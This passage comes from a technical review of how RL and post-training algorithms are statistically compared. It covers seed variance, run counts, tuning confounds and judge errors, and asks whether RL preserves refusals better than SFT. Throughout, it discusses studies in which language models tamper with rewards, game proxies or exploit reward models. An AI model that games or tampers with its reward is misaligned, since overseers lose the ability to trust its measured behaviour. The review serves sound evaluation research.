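An exact test can show how surprising this is. If reflection made no difference, the two tampering runs could be any two of the six. There are 15 such pairs, and three of them contain only reflection runs, so

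$$p = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2.$$

This is a one-sided test of whether reflection increases tampering. The two-sided p-value is 0.4. McKee-Reid and colleagues say only that reflection "may increase" gaming, and they warn that each run has high variance.

Three runs per method could never have given a significant result on this yes-or-no measure. Even if all three reflection runs had tampered and no standard run had, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.1. With four runs per method, the same split would give 0.03.

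Only one standard run completed all four training tasks, compared with two reflection runs. The researchers ended a run early if the model produced fewer than ten successful examples for the next task. Two standard runs ended after the second task, and one reflection run ended at the third, for which it produced only five examples. If the two completed reflection runs were the ones that tampered, as seems likely, then both completed reflection runs tampered and the one completed standard run did not, which gives a one-sided p of 1/3.

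Some of the apparent effect of reflection may therefore come from completing more training on gaming. But the standard run that finished had 342 examples of the last task, compared with 78 and 144 in the reflection runs, and it still didn't tamper. That is slight evidence against the strength-only explanation, and it comes from a single run.

The evaluation adds more uncertainty because the researchers sampled only 1,024 attempts from each model they evaluated on a task. A model that tampers once in 1,000 attempts on average would show no tampering in 36% of such samples. The zero count in the standard runs is therefore compatible with a very low rate of tampering.

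### Repeated evaluation and repeated training

Language-model papers often repeat the evaluation but not the training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025) evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing only the random seed used to sample answers moved a model's score by 5 to 15 percentage points. They call these figures standard deviations, but a score based on independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst scores.

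The smallest benchmark, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-parameter models that others had trained with RL, many of the improved scores fell within the range the starting model got across repeated evaluations. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks. Averaging measures one trained model more precisely, but it can't show what the same algorithm would have produced with another training seed.

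Variance between training runs can be larger than variance from sampling. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was about twice as large, even though the fine-tuning runs differed only in the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. Suppose the two variances are 2 and 1. One run evaluated once has a total variance of 3. Evaluating that run ten times and averaging the results reduces the variance to 2.1, while averaging three training runs, each evaluated once, reduces it to 1.

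Some recent work repeats the training, including *MLToolBench* (2026), which reports three RL seeds for each of two methods that train agents to do machine-learning work. On tasks similar to the training tasks, the new method had success rates of 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%, while ordinary outcome-based RL had 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. Three runs per method are plenty to establish a 21-point gap when each method's runs differ by only a point or two. They also reasonably support the five-point gap on less familiar tasks, where both methods had a standard deviation of 1 point.

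Studies of reward hacking can have much less evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines MONA, a training method meant to reduce reward hacking, mostly with one seed per setting. Its training runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original MONA work. Runs with a learned approval signal showed no hacking, but the paper acknowledges that weak optimization may partly explain this, since an agent that fails at everything can't hack. More seeds would reduce the uncertainty about these short runs but wouldn't show what happens after longer training.

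### The training seed, the sampled answers and the judge

Safety evaluations have the same two kinds of noise, and a judge model adds a different kind of error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

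At temperature zero, a model always outputs its most likely next token, so any difference between the five models comes from the training seed. At a temperature of 0.7, random sampling also contributes to the differences. The largest difference was for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another after four passes through the same data.

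The training seed probably accounts for much of that 9-point gap. As a rough estimate, with 440 requests and a rate near 78%, sampling new answers gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so sampling alone would typically spread five evaluations over less than 5 points. But this gap was the largest of many, so luck could have played a larger part than usual.

Fraser and colleagues also evaluated some models five times without retraining them. The results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the original ones. A researcher who estimated the noise by repeatedly evaluating the original model would therefore underestimate it for the fine-tuned models being compared.

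The seed could also reverse a conclusion. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models gave more harmful answers at a higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded the opposite. The broader finding that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful held in every combination of model and data.

The judge was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In earlier work, its agreement with human labels was 81% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Fraser and colleagues used only this judge, at temperature zero, so rerunning it would have reproduced its mistakes without revealing them. They cite work showing that judges can disagree on how to classify the same text, but didn't measure this themselves.

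A judge's errors can shrink a real gap or create a false one. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of gaming responses but also flags 10% of honest ones. If two algorithms truly game 20% and 40% of the time, the measured rates are 26% and 42%, so a 20-point gap becomes 16 points. If the judge also makes more errors on one algorithm's writing style, it can produce a gap between two algorithms that game equally often. More training runs would only make this false gap look more certain. Researchers can address this by having people check a sample of each algorithm's responses, or by using a second judge that makes different mistakes.

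The label may also miss how harmful a response is. Fraser and colleagues show two responses to the same request for hate speech, both of which the judge counted as fulfilling the request. The response from a fine-tuned Llama model was essentially harmless, while the one from a fine-tuned Mistral model was highly toxic.

### Runs for a given difference

For a measure that varies smoothly between runs, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs per algorithm:

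$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the algorithms. With this many runs, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, and halving the standard deviation divides it by four. Verma reports that one 4-bit training setup had about a third the standard deviation of the usual 16-bit one, which reduced the required number of runs from 56 to about 7.

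Giving both algorithms the same seeds may also help. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a formula for such paired comparisons,

$$n \approx \frac{8}{(\Delta/s)^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two runs in a pair. If sharing a seed doesn't make the runs more alike, then $s^2 = 2\sigma^2$ and the two formulas agree. Pairing saves runs only if some of the luck is shared. The order of the prompts is a good candidate, since it had a large effect on when hacking began in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

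The first four rows of the table below assume a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. For a difference of 10 points, the formula gives four runs, but a t-test needs about six because it must also estimate the standard deviation. The other rows cover exploits that each run either finds or misses, and use an approximation to the exact test.

| True difference between two algorithms | Approximate runs per algorithm |
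|---|---|
| Average gaming rate differs by 10 points | 6 |
| Average gaming rate differs by 5 points | 16 |
| Average gaming rate differs by 3 points | 44 |
| Average gaming rate differs by 2 points | 99 |
| 90% of runs find the exploit, against 10% | 7 |
| 75% of runs find the exploit, against 25% | 19 |
| 50% of runs find the exploit, against 20% | 45 |
| 50% of runs find the exploit, against 40% | 410 |

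## How much do tuning and implementation details decide the result?

More training runs give a better estimate of how an algorithm performs at its chosen settings. They can't show whether those settings suited one algorithm better than another, or whether a difference came from code that has little to do with either algorithm's main idea. In several well-known comparisons, settings and implementation details affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

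### PPO's gain over TRPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* why PPO earned more reward than its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. PPO uses clipping instead, which researchers widely credited for the improvement. But the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the TRPO baselines lacked. For example, it divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, lowered the learning rate during training, normalized the policy's inputs and capped the size of each gradient. Almost any algorithm of this type could use these additions.

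To separate the two explanations, Engstrom and colleagues built the two missing combinations. PPO-M keeps PPO's clipping but drops the additions, and TRPO+ adds them to TRPO. They tuned all four versions and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO-M (clipping only) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
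| TRPO+ (additions only) | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO (clipping and additions) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO beat TRPO by 501 points. Switching from TRPO's limit to clipping lost 56 points, and the additions then gained 557. In the opposite order, the additions gained 259 points and clipping gained 242. The split depends on the order because clipping helped only when the additions were present. Averaged over the two orders, the additions account for 408 of the 501 points on Walker2d and 397 of the 470 on Hopper. On Humanoid, they account for more than the whole gain, since TRPO+ beat PPO.

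The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the search for TRPO+'s settings also covered which additions to use, whereas PPO's additions came from a public code library. That may have helped TRPO+ on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues also tested PPO without clipping, again searching over the additions. It matched full PPO on Humanoid but scored well below it on Walker2d (2,867 against 3,292), so clipping can help.

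The additions also changed how far the policy moved in each update. With PPO-M, the KL divergence between successive policies rose over training. With full PPO, it peaked about halfway through and then fell, even though both versions used the same clipping rule. Neither version kept its changes within the clipping limit. Clipping has no effect on the first step of an update, so the optimizer's step size largely determines how far the policy moves in that step. Two runs labeled "PPO" can therefore differ in optimization strength because of details that may be missing from a paper.

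### The best of several attempts

Tuning can decide a comparison even when both implementations are sound. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared variants of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data and another learns to tell it from real data. Lucic and colleagues found that most variants reached similar scores with enough hyperparameter search and restarts, and that none consistently beat an early version. They suggest that reported improvements can come more from bigger computing and tuning budgets than from better algorithms.

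A fair report would therefore show how a method's best result depends on the number of settings tried. Dodge and colleagues proposed such a curve in *Show Your Work* (2019). Let $F(v)$ be the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$. The expected best score from $n$ random trials is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\left[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right].$$

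Here $F(v)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ trials score at most $v$, so the term in brackets is the probability that the best trial scores exactly $v$.

Suppose four equally likely settings give method A scores of 50, 52, 54 and 56, and method B scores of 30, 40, 55 and 65.

| Settings tried | A: expected best score | B: expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
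| 4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 64.4 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

A is better for a developer who can try only one setting, and B is better for everyone else. A paper that tried ten settings of A and one of B would report that A wins by 8 points on average, but if it tried ten settings of each, B would win by 8 or 9.

The result of a safety comparison also depends on what the hyperparameter search selects for. A team that keeps the setting with the highest proxy reward is in effect running best-of-n on whole training runs, so a longer search optimizes the proxy harder and may select for gaming. A team that keeps the setting with the lowest gaming rate can make its algorithm look safer than an equally safe baseline that was tuned less. For example, suppose two identical algorithms have gaming rates that vary roughly normally across settings and seeds, with a standard deviation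 of 5 points. If the team tries 27 settings of its own algorithm and runs the baseline once, its algorithm will look about 10 points safer on average.

### PPO before and after tuning

By 2024, DPO often led academic benchmarks, although the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had relied on PPO or similar methods. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO was doing badly because researchers had set it up badly. They took a common implementation, rescaled the advantages, used much larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it fixed.

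The table shows how those changes affected a 34-billion-parameter model's score on the easiest level of APPS, a set of programming problems. The score is the share of problems the model solved within five attempts. In the iterative DPO runs, the base model wrote programs, and the test cases determined which ones DPO trained the model to prefer.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
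| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| PPO with rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

The basic version of PPO loses to iterative DPO by 16 points, but PPO with all three changes wins by 10. A paper could have reported either result as a comparison of PPO and DPO.

Tuning didn't decide every comparison. On a dialogue task, the basic version of PPO scored 0.706 on a held-out reward model, ahead of iterative DPO at 0.678 and ordinary DPO at 0.611. Adding all three changes raised PPO's score only to 0.718.

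The moving reference model could skew a safety comparison. Xu and colleagues explain that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. A moving reference weakens that restraint, so the tuned PPO is probably also more strongly optimized. The stronger optimization is harmless when test cases supply an almost perfect reward, but it could increase gaming when the reward has flaws.

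Xu and colleagues also measured safety, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and preference data in which people had labeled responses for safety and helpfulness. Separate models scored the results, rating helpfulness relative to an existing safety-trained model.

| Training | Safe responses | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
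| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The 44-point safety gap between DPO and PPO disappeared without any change to DPO's loss. The gap depended on the starting model, the choice of pairs and whether DPO trained on the model's own recent responses. The paper's main benchmark table lists the 95.8% version simply as "DPO", so the gap there is about 4 points. The difference in helpfulness was harder to remove. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful, and the one DPO version that was more helpful than PPO gave unsafe responses to almost a fifth of the prompts.

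### Giving every algorithm the same search

An obvious remedy is to search equally hard for every algorithm's best settings. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this for sixteen algorithms (the abstract counts seventeen), using language models with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. They chose the algorithm-specific settings after consulting the algorithms' inventors. The experiments took more than 3,500 training runs and covered summarization, with either a learned or a rule-based reward, and a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness.

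Several fairly simple methods performed best, including DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and training on best-of-n samples. PPO wasn't among them. This version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it was closer to Xu and colleagues' iterative version than to the original offline method.

The evaluation can't reliably rank the methods within this group. A larger model compared each method's responses with the starting model's on 200 prompts, and its judgments matched the correct preference only about 70% of the time. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a true difference of 10 points between two win rates would shrink to 4, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 5 points.

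Giving every algorithm the same search isn't always fair, as the list of best settings shows. It covers fifteen algorithms on three tasks, and in 30 of those 45 cases the best learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the lowest value tried. In those cases, an even lower rate might have worked better. The search may therefore have been adequate for actor-critic, which did best at $10^{-6}$ on every task, but too narrow for plain REINFORCE, which did best at $10^{-7}$ on every task. IPO's best rate varied tenfold between tasks, so a developer couldn't safely reuse the rate from one task on another.

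Spangher and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between two ways of restraining a policy. Developers can take small training steps or keep the policy near the reference model, but doing both may restrain it too much. If so, a comparison with a fixed KL penalty but different learning rates doesn't hold optimization strength constant.

They also warn that some runs earned high rewards by repeating the same output. They picked the best runs by reward and word overlap with reference summaries, so their search could have favored settings that exploit the reward model.

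### Identical settings in OXRL

Another remedy is to give every algorithm the same code and settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a framework called OXRL to do this and used it for about 240 training runs. Li used eight algorithms to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, but ran the online RL methods only on the two smallest models. A separate experiment compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss, with five runs each. Li measured accuracy, not safety, but the framework's design would also suit a safety comparison.

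No variant was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss function has a negligible effect and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Two variants, ORPO and DPOP, scored about 4 points above DPO, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019. Neither difference counted as significant because Li reasonably required p < 0.0026 to allow for 19 comparisons. Li says that five runs per variant give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. But DPO's standard deviation between runs was 2.27 points, and with that much noise the difference would have to be at least 5.5 points for the same chance of detection. The experiment rules out large improvements at these settings, but it can't distinguish a useful improvement of 3 or 4 points from none.

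#### The data-sampler bug

A bug made the noise even harder to judge. OXRL shuffled its training data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless it is given another, and OXRL's code didn't give it one. For algorithms that learn from fixed data, every run therefore trained on the same examples in the same order, whatever its seed. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. Those identical scores aren't evidence that DPO is stable, because the same run was repeated three times.

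After fixing the bug, Li retrained five algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each and reports that the rankings held. DPO now averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, the two DPO runs with the fix scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

The repaired runs covered only a few of the 20 losses. In the larger experiment, 12 of the 20 ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, so for those losses the last four runs probably add little information. Yet the paper reports that accuracy varied for every loss, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or more. Identical models should have given identical answers, since the evaluation always took the most likely next token. The p-values are hard to trust until someone explains this variation.

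#### A ranking that reversed with model size

SimPO was the worst of the main offline methods at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, scoring 85.8% against 76.4% for SFT. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed, but LoRA made little difference when Li tried it at 3 billion parameters.

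Much of the reversal seems to reflect how the answers were formatted. The main score counted an answer only if it appeared in the expected format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by this rule but 62.9% under a flexible rule that accepted other formats, so the main results at that size are a poor measure of mathematical ability. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible rule would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raise SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, reducing the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6. A safety judge that recognizes only certain forms of refusal could create a false gap in the same way.

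#### The same number in different formulas

OXRL gave both DPO and SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1, but this number doesn't mean the same thing in the two methods. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a difference in the log probabilities of whole responses. SimPO first divides each log probability by the response's length, and it uses no reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\right),$$

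where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. For responses of 100 tokens, a change in the log probability of every token counts 100 times as much in DPO as in SimPO at the same $\beta$.

SimPO's developers used a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 in their own main experiments, at least 20 times Li's value. The effect of this choice can be worked out from the loss. The preferred response reaches the target margin when

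$$a_w - a_l = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

With Li's values, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats per token. The tokens of the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as likely, on (geometric) average, as those of the rejected one. With a $\beta$ of 2, the target would be 0.25 nats, or a factor of about 1.3. OXRL's version of SimPO therefore keeps pushing the two responses apart long after a conventional version would have eased off, and it has no reference model to limit the change. That could plausibly explain why it did so badly in the smaller models, and even fell below the untrained model at 3 billion parameters. It doesn't explain why the same setting did best at 7 billion. A run with a larger $\beta$ at each size would help show whether the small $\beta$ is responsible.

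OXRL also used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for all its algorithms. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, thirty times OXRL's rate, and called the training "lightweight". Many of the RL methods in Spangher and colleagues' search, on the other hand, did best at a tenth of OXRL's rate. A shared rate can easily be too low for one algorithm and too high for another. Yao and colleagues took the same risk when they gave GRPO, RLOO and DAPO one learning rate.

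Li argues that tuning each variant probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion, and that untuned defaults reflect what practitioners do. The second point is fair, and a comparison of defaults is useful to people who will use them. But tuning raised Xu and colleagues' PPO from 18.0% to 44.4%, so it is hard to be confident that tuning wouldn't move any of the 19 variants by a few points.

Using the same settings for every algorithm can also break one of them. In OXRL, the smallest model solved 19.6% of the problems before training but only 0.15% after training with CISPO, a GRPO variant, and its KL divergence became undefined. A safety test might rate such a model highly only because it can do so little.

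### Learning rates and safety scores

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence that the learning rate alone can change a safety score. They studied how fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakens a model's refusals. In one experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,000 examples that their method rated riskiest, none of which were openly harmful. The trained model gave harmful answers to 13.9% of a set of harmful questions when the learning rate was $10^{-5}$, and to 71.3% when it was $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

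Wang and colleagues compared sets of training examples, not algorithms, but the size of the effect matters for both. At the higher rate, the second-riskiest set led to harmful answers 29.5% of the time. If one team had tested the riskiest set at the lower rate and another had tested the second-riskiest at the higher rate, comparing their results would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

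Their work also contains an accidental comparison of two training methods. The 71.3% came from LoRA. Training all the model's weights on the riskiest examples gave only 10.7%, but at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the LoRA rate, because full fine-tuning needs smaller steps. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that full fine-tuning is safer. Using the same rate for both wouldn't make the comparison fair, since the same rate moves the two kinds of weights by different amounts. The models would have to be matched on something they have in common, such as how well they learned the harmless task.

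Safety can also fall abruptly. In another run, Wang and colleagues tracked how far the model's weights moved in a "danger direction", which they had found by fine-tuning a copy on harmful examples. Much of that movement happened while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Two similar methods could therefore get very different scores if a small difference in learning rate pushed only one of them past this drop.

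Settings in an earlier training stage can also affect the result. Kim and colleagues used GRPO to teach a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before answering it. They started with a short SFT stage on written examples of such reasoning, and compared a light version with a heavier one that used about three times the learning rate and twice as many passes through the data. After RL, the model with the heavier SFT had a worse trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. Kim and colleagues think the heavier SFT made the model's responses too uniform, which left RL less to explore. They changed the learning rate and the number of passes together, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

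Kim and colleagues also trained SFT and DPO baselines on the same prompts and with the same amount of computation as the RL runs. Both baselines generalized poorly to new attacks, and trying other training configurations didn't solve the problem. A bad learning rate is therefore less likely to be the only reason they did worse than RL.

### A ranking that held across learning rates

The best evidence against the importance of learning rates comes from text-to-image models. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven methods for removing unsafe concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then fine-tuned the treated models on harmless images and measured how much unsafe output came back. For a representative group of methods, they varied the learning rate of this fine-tuning from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. Safety fell smoothly as the rate rose, but the methods' ranking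 stayed the same. Wang and colleagues similarly found that their sets of training examples kept the same ranking at every learning rate they tried.

So changing the learning rate doesn't necessarily reorder a ranking, as long as everything compared gets the same change. But Alam and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning that came after the safety methods, so their experiment doesn't show that the methods themselves had fair settings. A method whose own learning rate was too low would have kept its disadvantage at every point in the test.

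The ranking was also less stable when Alam and colleagues changed the type of fine-tuning. They compared training all the weights of the image-generating network with a lighter procedure that used LoRA, fewer passes over the data and a different range of data sizes. UCE fell from second place under full training to seventh under the lighter procedure, while Scissorhands rose from eighth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.6.

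Some of these shifts may be noise. The published settings list a single seed, and the robustness score exaggerates small differences. If $\Delta$ is the change in the percentage of harmful outputs, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}.$$

Taken literally, this gives a score of 0.5 to a model that didn't change. The lowest score under full training, 0.149, then corresponds to an increase of 1.7 percentage points in harmful outputs. That is small enough that another seed might have produced a different ranking.

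## Does reinforcement learning keep a model safer than supervised fine-tuning?

Developers often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for another task, such as mathematics. This can weaken the refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful, an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages a model's existing abilities. Several studies report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

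Forgetting is a separate problem from gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed more often after RL training, but they may still have refused harmful requests as reliably as before.

### Two studies that favor RL

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested whether RLVR on mathematics and code weakens refusals. They gave models 1,418 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. One judge model scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or not. The average score fell by 0.019 after RLVR, which is indistinguishable from no change, and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

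The two SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, came from other research groups. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the fairest comparison is with the one RLVR model that also started from that model. The last column of this table pools results for all harmful requests.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| RLVR | 82.2% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
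| SFT (OpenThinker) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 44.1% |

The SFT models gained at least 40 points on AIME24, while the RLVR model gained 3.4, or about one more problem out of 30. RLVR may have preserved most of the refusals because it changed the model so little. Even so, harmful responses rose by 4 points, more than sampling error would explain. The two SFT models also differ by 19 points despite sharing an algorithm and a starting model, so the data or the settings must matter a lot.

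The average for RLVR covers six pairs of models, and large drops in two of them offset this increase. Those two pairs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 60% of the requests before any RL, and their rates fell by 9 and 20 points. In the other four pairs, the rate rose by 0.6 to 4 points. The best evidence for the claim is probably the pair that started from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter pretrained model. RLVR raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, but its rate of harmful responses only from 26% to 29%. However, that starting model had no safety training after pretraining, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

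Cho and colleagues report no learning rates or KL divergences for either kind of training. The training data also differed, because their own RLVR runs used standard sets of math problems and the SFT models were trained on other collections. The comparison at 32 billion parameters therefore controls only for the starting model.

They also prove that RLVR preserves safety exactly if, for each prompt, a response's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its safety. Reweighting responses by reward then leaves the share of safe ones unchanged. This result doesn't address the main danger, that updates on mathematics prompts may change how the network responds to harmful prompts. Without independence, their limit on the change in safety is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance between policies. If RL takes a model from solving a problem with probability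 $p$ to always solving it, and changes nothing else, then $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$. For $p = 0.5$ the limit is 100 percentage points, the largest change possible.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, studied a different case, in which safety is the goal of training. They trained reasoning models on the prompts in STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples. For SFT, they trained on the dataset's written responses for five passes at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Each update used 256 examples, so there were only about 20 updates. For RL, they used REINFORCE++, an algorithm without a value model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the models' responses.

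| Model | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME24 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| with SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| with SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL made both models safer than SFT did on both benchmarks. Both methods used the same prompts, but Jia and colleagues don't report RL's learning rate or either method's KL. Because this training aims at safety, a method that optimizes less will look less safe, and SFT's 20 small updates may have been too few. RL also had richer feedback, since the reward model could score every new response. Kim and colleagues' RL runs likewise generalized better to new attacks than their SFT baseline.

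One measurement suggests that RL changed the model less than SFT did outside safety. Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was at words like "wait" and "hmm" in its mathematical reasoning. Its average uncertainty was 3.12 bits before fine-tuning, 3.00 after RL and 2.73 after SFT.

### Forgetting across many settings

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods more carefully, though on general skills, not refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language model, the SFT grid had 80 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes, and the RL grid had ten. RL used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, while SFT imitated correct responses from other sources, including DeepSeek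 R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science.

They then drew a frontier for each method, showing how much old ability a model kept at each level of new-task performance. On the language benchmarks, the old abilities included general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss of old abilities. SFT reached similar scores only by losing some of those abilities, with the steepest losses in mathematics. The SFT runs on science showed the same trade-off when repeated with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

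A single badly tuned run can't explain a gap between frontiers. But the lowest SFT learning rate for the language model was $10^{-5}$, so the search doesn't show how SFT would have performed at lower rates.

Shenfeld and colleagues next looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training algorithm. They needed hundreds of runs, so they built a toy version with a small network. They first trained the network on two tasks, recognizing clothes and telling whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. It answered the second task by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes.

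Forgetting followed nearly the same curve for RL and SFT when plotted against KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96) when the starting model came first in the KL formula, and 93% when it came second, as is usual. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, KL gave an $R^2$ of 0.71.

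Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a popular explanation, that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. They traced the unchanged weights to a low-precision number format, which rounded small updates away. With higher precision, RL performed identically but no longer left most of the weights unchanged.

### The oracle and distillation tests

A correlation can't show that KL explains the gap between the algorithms, because RL might have some other protective property that goes with low KL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this possibility by changing the SFT data while keeping the same loss.

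In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which distribution of fully correct answers was closest to the starting model's own. They trained the network with SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution. It forgot less than with RL and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. If RL had a special protective effect, SFT should still have forgotten more.

The other test was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, so SFT can preserve old abilities as well as RL does if the examples are right. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with language models. SFT on responses collected during a GRPO run gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

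### Why training on its own responses keeps a policy close

Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail. Let $p$ be the current policy for some prompt and $S$ the set of correct responses. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct responses,

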